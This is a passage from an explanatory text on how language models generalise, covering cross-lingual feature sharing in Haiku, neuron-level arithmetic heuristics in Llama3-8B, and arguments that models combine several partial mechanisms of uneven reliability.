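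The overlap between the features active in paragraphs and in their translations was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were more specific to each language. Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between English and Chinese, which use different scripts. English still had a special role, because many shared features had stronger connections to English words than to the equivalent words in other languages.

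These results show how knowledge could transfer between languages, but the researchers did not test whether Haiku performs better on tasks where its languages share more features. The poor results on worded sums in Spanish and Italian came from other models, but they show that accuracy can differ widely between languages despite partial sharing.

### Many partial mechanisms

A model may also generalise without a single general procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic in four models, mainly Llama3-8B. They found that keeping about 200 neurons in each of the later MLP blocks was enough for high faithfulness. Most of these neurons responded to simple numerical patterns. For instance, one was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and made the model more likely to output numbers in that range.

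Together, several such rules can give an exact answer. For 226 − 68, suppose that one neuron favours numbers from 150 to 180 and another favours numbers ending in 8. That leaves 158, 168 and 178. If a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 158 fits all three. The model could answer correctly without having seen this subtraction, but it could fail on other numbers if one of the necessary rules did not cover them.

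Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with a robust algorithm. They classified 91% of the important neurons as heuristics, counting a neuron if the prompts that activated it most matched a rule closely enough. However, they classified each neuron separately. A neuron in Llama's shared addition mechanism may respond only to multiples of five, which looks like a heuristic, but the group it belongs to computes a position on a circle. A neuron's simple response pattern therefore does not rule out a more general procedure in the group.

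Queloz and Beckmann similarly argue that language models contain many mechanisms of uneven reliability, which can support, replace or override one another. A model may answer correctly using different combinations of mechanisms on different inputs. If a known circuit is inactive on a new input, the model may still have another reliable way to reach the answer. The evidence that models normally contain several sufficient circuits is weaker, since it relies partly on the low-overlap circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 by running them in isolation.

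On their account, a model can contain a suitable circuit and still fail on a new input, because the circuit is inactive, receives the wrong information or has less influence than a less reliable mechanism. In one example they discuss, a transformer trained on taxi routes had an accurate internal map of Manhattan, but its signal for the taxi's current position became too weak on unusually long trips and forced detours. They also discuss a 2025 study by Rai and colleagues, in which strengthening a model's more reliable mechanisms for balancing brackets raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

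In the bracket experiment, researchers changed the mechanisms and the model's answers improved, which is evidence that correlations cannot provide. Merullo and colleagues did something similar when they made GPT-2 Medium's inhibition heads work on the colour task. But an explanation that allows any combination of mechanisms to count as the reason for a success could fit almost any result. To explain generalisation, researchers would have to identify the combination in advance and predict which new inputs it will handle correctly.
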